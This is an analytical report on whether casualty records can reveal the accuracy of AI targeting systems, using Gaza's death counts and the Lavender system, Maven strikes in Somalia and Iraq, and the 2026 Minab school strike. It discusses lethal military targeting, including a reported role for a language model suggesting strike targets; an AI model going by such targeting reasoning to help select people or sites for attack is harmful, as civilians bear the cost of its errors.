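Gaza's death records cannot be used to test the claim that Lavender was right about nine people in ten. The records are unusually detailed for a place at war, and researchers have checked the total number of deaths fairly well. But the number of fighters among the dead is disputed, and even an exact count would not show how often the system marked the right person.

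### How the ministry counts

Gaza's health ministry publishes the names, ages and sex of the dead, but not whether they were combatants. Its death toll reached 74,812 in early December 2026, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026).

In the first months of the war, staff counted bodies in hospital morgues and recorded identity numbers for most of them. As hospitals stopped working, the ministry also began accepting reports from relatives and cases with incomplete details. Of the 34,844 deaths counted by May 2024, hospitals had reported 21,058 and relatives 3,715, according to Ynet's *IDF officials shift stance, accept Gaza Health Ministry data on death toll*. The ministry had only partial details for the other 10,071, or 29 per cent. Fabian reports in *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* that by January 2026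 the ministry had names and identity numbers for more than 90 per cent of the bodies found.

The total leaves out people whose bodies are still under the rubble, about 10,000 by the Gaza authorities' estimate. It also does not separate people killed by Israel from those killed by Hamas. In 2024 Israel's foreign ministry accused Hamas of manipulating the numbers. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, a review of the evidence with its own estimates, notes that recent studies have found no sign of systematic over-reporting.

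### Checks on the total

Statisticians can use the overlap between lists to estimate how many deaths are on none of them. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a collection of obituaries has 500, and 300 people are on both. The hospital list therefore includes 60 per cent of the people with obituaries. If it also includes 60 per cent of everyone who died, the total is 600 ÷ 0.6, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 different people, so 200 of the dead are on neither.

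The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If families who reach a hospital are also more likely to post an obituary, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With a third list, researchers can account for some of these links.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by the end of June 2024, with a 95 per cent range of 55,298 to 78,525. They used the ministry's hospital lists, its online survey of relatives, and obituaries on social media, and averaged several models of how the lists might be linked. The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths for the same period, according to LSHTM, the London university where some of the researchers work. The ministry's figure was therefore 41 per cent below the estimate. The New Arab's *Israel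 denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) describes the real toll as around 40 per cent higher than the official one, but calculated that way, the difference is 70 per cent.

Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, told NZ Herald that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested. Two of the three lists came from the ministry, and the ranges from different plausible models spanned 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Even the lowest figure is well above the ministry's.

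Spagat also helped to run a survey that did not use the ministry's lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households around New Year 2025. They asked one adult in each to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and say what had happened to each person. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently. Scaling this up to the whole population gives an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, about 35 per cent lower.

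The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned displaced people from those areas. They also could not learn about households in which everyone had died. Both gaps probably make the estimate too low. However, a single team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, which could make the estimate too high. The researchers found no fault in the team's work and explained its high count by the places it had visited, which were heavily bombed areas and shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without that team's data the estimate falls to 64,100, still far above the ministry's count.

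In January 2026, senior Israeli officers anonymously told reporters that the military estimated about 70,000 deaths in the war, not counting the missing. The ministry's figure at the time was 71,667. A day later, the military said the published details did not reflect its official data, according to Ayyub (2026), in *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza*. It did not offer another total. The military's estimate is therefore not officially confirmed, but it fits the other evidence, which suggests that the ministry's total is too low rather than too high.

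### Israel's changing count of dead fighters

The officers at the briefing said they were still working out how many of the dead were fighters. Israeli officials had been announcing figures since the first weeks of the war. +972 Magazine collected most of the figures below, and the last is from Fabian.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Fighters killed in Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Senior security official | More than 10,000 |
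| December 2023 | Military assessment for the government | 7,860 |
| February 2024 | Military spokesperson | 13,000 |
| A week later | Army | 12,000 |
| August 2024 | Army | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | Army | 14,000 |
| January 2025 | Chief of staff | 20,000 |
| By October 2025 | Military | At least 22,000 |

The announced count of the dead fell three times, although a true count can only rise. Part of the change may be because some announcements covered only Hamas, while others included Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The October figure also included only deaths the army considered highly probable.

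Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that some of the larger figures probably came from the army's Southern Command, which kept an estimate of 17,000 without a list of names. Field commanders supplied much of that estimate by reporting how many "terrorists" their troops had killed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people were labelled terrorists after they died. A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz examined a similar claim of 200 dead and found that only ten could be confirmed as Hamas operatives.

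### The database of names

The leaked intelligence database that +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on in August 2025 starts instead from 47,653 named people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it listed 8,900 of them as dead, including 1,570 listed as "probably dead". The ministry's toll was then about 53,000, so named fighters made up 17 per cent of the dead, or 14 per cent if only the certain deaths are counted. The journalists therefore put the civilian share at 83 per cent or more.

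In July the military told +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting dead fighters was a complex process drawing on many sources, and it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, it said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect what was in its systems. It did not publish the correct figures or explain why its answer had changed.

The database could easily undercount fighters. It omits those whom intelligence staff could not identify by name and people who fought without joining either group. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war, and older captured documents would not include them. Fighters may also lie dead under collapsed tunnels without anyone on the Israeli side knowing.

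It could also overcount. The names reportedly come from the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. As with any captured roster, some people listed may have left the groups or had jobs that do not make them lawful targets. Some of the 1,570 people counted as "probably dead" may also be alive.

The share of fighters among the dead also depends on the total death toll. If the ministry was still missing 35 per cent of violent deaths in May 2025, the true toll was about 81,000, and 8,900 fighters would be 11 per cent of it. If the database had also missed half of the dead fighters, the share would be 22 per cent.

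The armed groups could settle some of this but have reasons not to. FDD's Long War Journal (2025), published by an American think tank, thought it highly doubtful that any faction would give detailed and genuine figures for its losses. In December 2024, officials of both groups told a Palestinian analyst that they had lost about 6,500 members, including political staff. That number is close to the database's, but it dates from five months earlier and comes from people with an interest in a low number. Islamic Jihad's armed wing has since published some names and was still adding more on saraya.ps (2026) in June.

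### What age and sex can reveal

The ages and sexes of the dead rule out some of the claims. In May 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that about one civilian had died for every fighter. Jamaluddine and colleagues had age and sex data for 28,257 people who had died by the end of June, and 59 per cent of them were women, children or people aged 65 and over. Netanyahu's ratio would require every man of working age among the dead to have been a fighter, along with some of the women, children or older people.

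Comparing deaths among men and women gives a rough estimate of the number of fighters killed. In the household survey, about 32,900 men and 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 had died violently by January 2025. If civilian men had died as often as women, the extra 16,300 men would be fighters, or 22 per cent of the dead.

Civilian men may well have died more often than civilian women, though, perhaps because they went out more to find food or dig for survivors. Even among children aged 5 to 11, the survey found 23 violent deaths of boys and 16 of girls, although numbers that small could differ by chance. Given sampling error alone, the number of extra deaths among men could be between roughly 9,000 and 23,000, if the errors in the two estimates are independent. That range includes the chief of staff's 20,000, and its low end is just above the database's 8,900.

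The survey also found that about 12,200 people were missing, including about 8,500 men aged 18 to 64. The researchers counted all of them as alive because they had no basis for estimating how many were dead. If many of the missing were fighters who died in tunnels, the number of dead fighters would be higher than either the database or the survey suggests.

### One death toll, two error rates

Suppose the 17 per cent is exactly right, and an army bombs the homes of men its software has marked. Each strike kills the marked man and some civilians around him. The table shows two invented campaigns.

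| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 10 | 15 |
| Marked men who were fighters | 9 | 9 |
| Marked men who were not | 1 | 6 |
| Other people killed | 43 | 38 |
| Total dead | 53 | 53 |
| Fighters' share of the dead | 17% | 17% |

Suppose the software is right 90 per cent of the time in campaign A and 60 per cent in campaign B, but both campaigns kill 53 people, nine of them fighters. Even if a ministry recorded every name correctly and an intelligence service identified every fighter, nobody could tell from the totals which campaign had taken place.

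In general, let p be the share of marked people who are fighters, which is the system's positive predictive value among the people struck. Let k be the average number of other people who die in each strike. Every strike then causes 1 + k deaths, of which p on average are fighters, so the fighters' share of the dead is:

s = p ÷ (1 + k)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the same share s can come from a more accurate system with more bystanders per strike or a less accurate one with fewer. The next table shows the value of k that each combination requires. The 14 and 17 per cent shares come from the database. The 31 per cent share is the military's claim of 22,000 dead fighters divided by the roughly 71,000 deaths by the October 2025 ceasefire.

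| Marked people who are fighters (p) | k if s is 14% | k if s is 17% | k if s is 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.8 | Impossible |

A high civilian share of deaths is not evidence that Lavender marked the wrong people. If each strike killed its target and about five civilians, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians even if every target had been correctly identified. Officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior suspect, so five would have been well within its limits. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* documented 65 incidents in October 2023 that each killed at least 20 civilians.

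It is no evidence that Lavender marked the right people either. If the military's higher count of fighters is correct, that count would still be consistent with a system that was right 60 per cent of the time, as long as slightly fewer than one other person died per strike on average. Within this model, the share s sets only a minimum for p, because k cannot be negative. The database's figures would therefore rule out a system that was right less than 14 or 17 per cent of the time.

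The ages and sexes of the dead do not show which campaign is closer to what happened. People marked by mistake are mostly adult men, so campaign B should kill more men than campaign A. By January 2025, men aged 18 to 64 made up 46 per cent of the deaths in the ministry's records. Campaign B would produce that figure if a quarter of the bystanders were men of those ages, and campaign A would produce it if a third were, but nobody knows which share is closer to the truth.

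### Where the model fails

The model assumes that all the deaths resulted from strikes on marked people, which is untrue of Gaza. Many people died in ground fighting, in strikes on buildings chosen for other reasons, or when they were fired on while looking for food. Nobody has published the number who died in strikes on people marked by Lavender. If it was 10,000 of the 53,000, anywhere from none to nearly nine in ten of those 10,000 could be among the database's 8,900 dead fighters, so the figures would no longer set even a minimum value for p.

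The share of fighters among the dead also changed a good deal during the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), using data from the conflict monitor Acled, implies that fighters were about 6 per cent of those killed between March and September 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reports that about 420 (42 per cent) of the roughly 1,000 people killed in the nine months after the October ceasefire were fighters.

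The newspaper concludes that fighters probably made up more than half of those Israel killed, because Hamas killed some of the 1,000. That would require Hamas to have killed more than 160 of the 1,000, whereas the article mentions "dozens or more". Different sources also counted the deaths in the two periods, using different definitions. Still, the change from 6 to 42 per cent more likely reflects a change in the fighting than a sevenfold improvement in targeting software.

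Some strikes missed the man they were meant to kill. If h is the chance that he dies, and the bystanders die either way, the formula becomes:

s = ph ÷ (h + k)

With p at 90 per cent, h at 80 per cent and s at 17 per cent, k is 3.4 instead of 4.3. Other fighters may also have been in the house. If every strike killed the marked man and one in 20 of the bystanders was a fighter, k would be about 6.1. Neither h nor the number of fighters among the bystanders is public.

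The word "fighter" may also mean different things in the two figures. The database lists people whom Israel considered active in an armed wing, while the staff who checked Lavender's sample may have counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a fighter. The same policeman could then count as a correct identification in calculating the 90 per cent figure and as a civilian in calculating the 17 per cent figure.

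The figures show that the killing was not random. About 19 per cent of the people in the database had died by May 2025, compared with about 2 per cent of everyone else in Gaza, based on the ministry's toll. Part of that gap is because the people listed are probably almost all men, who died more often than women and children. Much of the rest could come from ground combat, in which armed men die whether or not software has marked them.

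### What a record of each strike would add

An air strike in Rafah shows how much outsiders can already reconstruct. At about 1 a.m. on 22 October 2023, an explosion destroyed the Mansour family's home and killed 13 people. Airwars matched the names to the ministry's list and at first recorded all of the dead as civilians. In March 2026, Islamic Jihad named one of them, 28-year-old Abdullah Mansour, as a commander in the administration unit of its Rafah brigade. Airwars then stopped classifying him as a civilian. The 12 civilians killed included his pregnant wife and their three young children.

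If Mansour was the target, the strike counts as a correct identification with 12 bystanders killed. If the army was after a different man in the house who was not a fighter, the strike counts as a mistake, and Mansour was a fighter killed by chance. The names of the dead are the same either way. Only the Israeli military's files could show whom it meant to kill and whether Lavender had marked him.

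To separate an accurate system with many bystanders from an inaccurate one with fewer, investigators would need four facts about each strike:

- the name of the person the army meant to kill, with his score and the threshold on that day
- whether he died in the strike
- whether he was a fighter, judged on evidence the system had not used
- the names of the other dead, and whether any of them were fighters

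They could then count p and k directly, without examining every strike. A random sample of 300 strikes on marked people would include about 270 correctly marked men if p were 90 per cent and about 180 if it were 60 per cent. That difference is far larger than the sampling error, but it may not be larger than the uncertainty from men whose status nobody could determine.

The total number of strikes alone would help. If every strike killed the marked man and no other fighters, p would equal the number of fighters killed divided by the number of strikes. With 9,000 fighters killed, p would be 90 per cent for 10,000 strikes and 60 per cent for 15,000. The Jerusalem Post's *Military releases report of defense accomplishments on Oct. 7 anniversary* gives the only available total, about 65,000 targets struck in Gaza over three years, but this is much too broad because it does not separate attacks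 on marked people from attacks on tunnels, weapons stores and other sites.

The military could also test Lavender without examining any strike, by comparing the people it had marked by late October 2023 with the 47,653 names in the database. If those names come from captured documents, they are largely independent of the phone data behind Lavender's scores. A high match rate would therefore support the 90 per cent figure much better than a second review of the same files would. A low match rate would be harder to interpret, because the documents may be incomplete and a man missing from them is not necessarily a civilian.

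## Do civilian casualty records show whether AI made strikes more accurate?

Existing casualty records cannot show whether AI has made strikes more or less accurate. Even if a military can't say which of the people it killed were fighters, outsiders can compare how often its strikes harmed civilians before and after it adopted AI. Journalists made one such comparison, for Somalia, and found more harm after AI was adopted, but too much else changed in the same years to tell whether AI was the cause.

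### Somalia before and after Maven

US special forces began using Maven's computer vision at Baledogle, a Somali air base, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the programme. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

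| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more than twice as many strikes. If strikes had still killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

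Only the change per strike could be evidence about accuracy, and it rests on few cases. The count went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, the 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of 17, so chance alone could explain the difference.

Civilian harm is also an imperfect measure of misidentification. A strike that kills a correctly identified target counts as harming civilians if it also kills his civilian passenger. If a strike kills a herder whom everyone mistook for a fighter, his death may not be counted as civilian harm at all.

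The rules for strikes changed at about the same time as the technology. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike, or both.

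The dates allow a better comparison than the published one. The "before" period includes about nine months when the looser rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived. Comparing those months with the two years that followed would hold the formal rules roughly constant, and comparing them with 2016 would give some idea of the effect of the looser rules alone. But the published totals don't split the period this way, and a rate based on nine months of strikes would be even less reliable than the one based on the 64.

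Official casualty figures do not show whether AI made strikes more accurate. The two deaths that US Africa Command still acknowledged in early 2020 both came from one strike in April 2018. All the harm in that count, too, came after Maven, but a single strike is too little evidence to support a conclusion. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) list seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in total. The command accepted none for that year.

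Later comparisons will have even less official data because the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

The Somali figures also reflect early software. Google was still Maven's main technology partner when the algorithms reached Baledogle, and Shabibi recounts that Palantir stepped in after Google withdrew in 2018. The first models recognised objects poorly in unfamiliar terrain, but Somalia should have been one of the easier places for them because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. If the military tried new software where it was more tolerant of mistakes, harm could have been high there for reasons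 unrelated to the algorithms.

In reply to the study, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The Somali data don't support this claim, since the rate of harm did not fall, but they don't refute it either, because looser rules might have raised the rate by more than the software lowered it. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept adds that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

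### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In one case, an official statement seemed to supply the missing information about whether AI was used. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. No American official had said this publicly about particular strikes before.

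One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, his brother told Airwars. The Pentagon later accepted that the night's strikes had caused one civilian casualty, and the family received a letter of condolence that didn't explain what had happened.

Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that, after a comprehensive internal investigation, there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

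These two answers are consistent only if "no indication" means that the investigators' file doesn't mention AI. That would not be surprising, since the investigators may not have checked whether software proposed the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target.

Even if the command did establish that Maven had found the car, this wouldn't show that Maven was wrong. If the software marked the car as a possible threat and it belonged to a militia, the identification was correct, and the failure would lie in the forecast of civilian harm or in a decision to accept the risk to anyone nearby. If the car belonged to a neighbour, the identification was false. The car's owner is not identified in the letter or the spokesperson's answers.

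Dividing the one accepted casualty by 85 targets would give an unreliable error rate of 1.2 per cent. Local reports put the number of civilians killed that night at up to three, and also mention up to five dead medical workers from an Iraqi militia force. The figure of 85 is also uncertain, because the command no longer knows which strikes Moore meant.

### One total, two opposite effects

To calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes, an evaluator needs to know how many strikes used AI and how many of those were mistakes. Casualty monitors can sometimes count some of the mistakes, but only the military can provide the number of strikes that used AI, and that number is classified.

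Without a record of which strikes used AI, the same casualty data could mean that AI made strikes more accurate or less accurate. The table uses the 153 Somali strikes from the later period, roughly 31 of which harmed civilians, and assumes for illustration that Maven contributed to 51 of the 153.

| | Strikes | Harmful strikes if AI made things worse | Harmful strikes if AI made things better |
|---|---|---|---|
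| Without Maven | 102 | 15 (15%) | 26 (25%) |
| With Maven | 51 | 16 (31%) | 5 (10%) |
| Total | 153 | 31 | 31 |

In the third column, harm without Maven stays near its earlier rate, and Maven doubles it. In the last column, looser rules increase harm everywhere except where Maven helps. An outsider who sees only the bottom row cannot tell these cases apart, even if monitors have carefully investigated each death.

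Knowing which strikes used AI would not be enough to show whether it made them more accurate. Commanders might use the software mostly for hurried strikes in crowded places, which would make it look dangerous, or mostly for strikes on isolated camps, which would make it look safe. An evaluator would have to compare similar strikes, or persuade commanders to introduce the software in some units before others, ideally choosing the first units at random.

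The record would also have to describe what the software did. Klare reports that Maven Smart System helps staff choose the unit and weapons for a strike, as well as find targets. If staff used it only to choose the aircraft, a wrong target is not a software error. A tick-box marked "AI used" would mix those strikes with others in which the software had proposed the target.

Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. In the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, helicopters fired on a vehicle that the Maven software had detected, but Maven's part became public only in 2026. By then the military had rejected the survivor's claim of harm, and it never released the results of a second review.

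### What investigators have learned about Minab

The strike on the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is unusual in having a reliable count of the dead and no doubt about who they were. Iranian officials initially reported 168 deaths. In April the county prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including an unborn child, after an inquiry using DNA tests. By October, Airwars (2026) had identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures.

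It is also fairly clear that the mistake came from outdated records. Central Command used coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database still placed the school inside the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The UN mission found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

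Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike have changed as more officials have talked. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account. In September, Bloomberg's sources in the internal review described a larger role for the software, saying that Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

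"Humans did it" and "AI did it" are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because people labelled the building and failed to correct the label, the software passed the label on as a recommendation, and other people accepted it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account does not contradict this, since it describes Maven as informing human decisions.

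The reports conflict more seriously on whether anyone received a warning. According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff had expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence, and it did not. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts may have belonged to a different program from Maven. They may also have flagged only the age of a record, while staff expected the software to detect errors in its contents. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a useful warning from the technology, but if staff saw no warning, they were relying on a check that the software did not perform.

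It is also unclear what Maven based its recommendation on. If it only retrieved an entry from the database, it did not assess the building, and tests of its object recognition would not have predicted the mistake. If it also analysed recent images and still proposed the site, its recognition failed too. *The New York Times* reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account explains how the school got on the list.

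The Pentagon's own report might answer these questions, but in late October the Pentagon had still not announced a publication date. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the military had delayed the usual intelligence review of the strike, and one official accused Central Command of blocking anyone from looking into it.

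### How a correct label goes out of date

The database entry for the Minab building was probably correct when it was written, but it was not updated when the building's use changed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building stood inside the Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The walls and separate entrances seem to have been finished by 2017. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school had a website and was active on social media.

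Labels of this kind decay even if nobody makes a new mistake. Take an invented list of 1,000 buildings, all correctly labelled as military on the day an analyst enters them. If 2 per cent of those still in military use pass to civilians each year, the number of wrong labels after t years is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.98ᵗ)

That gives 20 wrong labels after one year and about 183 after ten, by which time a list that started 100 per cent accurate would be 82 per cent accurate. If staff rechecked every building every two years, the list would never have more than about 40 wrong labels.

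Labels therefore become less reliable as they age, so an accuracy figure for a target list needs a date. Some labels go out of date faster than others. A missile silo is unlikely to become a clinic, but barracks, offices and houses on the edge of a base change hands easily. Those are also the buildings where a strike based on an outdated label is most likely to kill civilians.

Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information who did not compare new and old satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt the label. This is a fair defence of someone who saw only the database entry, but a weaker one for anyone who looked at a recent picture, because commercial images showed the painted walls and the football pitch by 2018. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested a detailed comparison.

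Minab sets only a lower limit on the error rate for the whole campaign. One wrong target among the 1,000 or more that US forces struck on the first day is an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. The true rate could be that low or many times higher, because few of the other sites have been examined as closely. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, but Klare notes that news organisations published pictures of other destroyed civilian facilities.

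### Faster targeting is not more accurate targeting

Officials have published several figures for the speed of AI-assisted targeting but none for its error rate. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency that runs much of Maven, said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". According to Bloomberg, the software cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes. After the 2024 strikes, Moore said, "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed."

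A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day strikes one every 86 seconds on average. Staff can spend longer than that on each target, since planners prepare many of them long before a war. But early preparation helps only if somebody checks the target again shortly before the strike, and it appears that nobody did so effectively at Minab.

Central Command's civilian harm team, which looked for danger to civilians, had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation with a headline that goes further than its contents. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets among them and worked for 24 hours without a break, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each target. One person would have had less than a minute and a half. No civilian harm specialist assessed the school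 site.

The pace of strikes also affects how accurate a system has to be. A force that strikes 100 targets a day and is wrong about 2 per cent of them makes two mistakes a day. If software lets it strike 1,000 a day, it must cut its error rate to 0.2 per cent to keep the number of mistakes at two. If it cuts the rate only to 1 per cent, it can correctly report that AI has halved its error rate, but it will make ten mistakes a day. Total civilian deaths can therefore rise even when targeting becomes more accurate, which is another reason not to judge the algorithms by the tripling in Somalia.

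A faster process could in principle produce fewer mistakes, because an analyst who saves two hours compiling a list could spend them comparing photographs. That depends on how commanders use the time, and in the Iran campaign they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets.

### Could AI catch the next mistake?

There is a good case that AI could make strikes more accurate. Larry Lewis, a former State Department adviser on civilian harm, has argued in work for the research organisation CNA that software could warn crews when civilians enter a target area, or when the people tracking a vehicle have lost it and begun following another. Tired people watching a screen can miss these things, and a program dedicated to looking for them may detect them sooner.

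Minab is an even better example, because the evidence that could have saved the school was already in a system unconnected to the main database. Software that searched both systems, or just looked for websites of schools near each target, might have found the contradiction in seconds. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan. The company says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

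A checking program of this kind has to find mistakes without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. The program flags 18 of the 20, but also a fifth of the correct ones, or 196. Staff then have 214 alerts, of which about one in 12 is a real mistake. If they investigate every alert, they remove 18 wrong targets. If they are in a hurry and have learned that most alerts are false, they may dismiss them all, and all 20 wrong targets stay on the list even though the program found 90 per cent of them. CNN's account of ignored warnings may describe something like this, although its sources did not say how many alerts staff received or how many were justified.

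The program also needs evidence beyond what the original analysts used, because rereading an outdated entry will not show that it is outdated.

Testers could check all of this without a war. They could take several hundred sites whose present use they know for certain, give some of them outdated military labels, and count how many of those labels the program flags and how many correct labels it flags by mistake. They could then repeat the exercise with real staff under realistic time pressure and count how many wrong targets get through. The second result matters more because it measures the people and the software together.

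### Demands for tests and records

Human Rights Watch, the researchers Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey, and others have called for independent testing of AI targeting systems. Members of Congress have mostly asked for facts about particular strikes. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven Smart System, to identify the Minab school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request. In October Representative Jason Crow asked when the Pentagon would release its investigation.

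The Pentagon has said little except that the Minab inquiry is still open, and it keeps the number of strikes that used Maven classified. Secrecy has some justification, since an enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow or from steep angles would know when and where to move. That is a reason not to publish detailed test results, but it isn't a reason to stop outside experts with security clearance from running the tests. An enemy would learn very little about how to hide a missile launcher from an overall error rate or a count of AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians.

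Urgency is a better reason to skip a check on a rocket crew about to fire than on a building that has been in a database for years, but it doesn't justify failing to record afterwards which program proposed the target. Much of that record could be made automatically. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If staff had copied that disclosure into the strike log, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

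International rules are unlikely to require this soon. In November 2026, governments met at the United Nations to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's report, the treaty would not cover target identification systems such as Maven, because the UN definition applies only to a single system that both selects and strikes a target.
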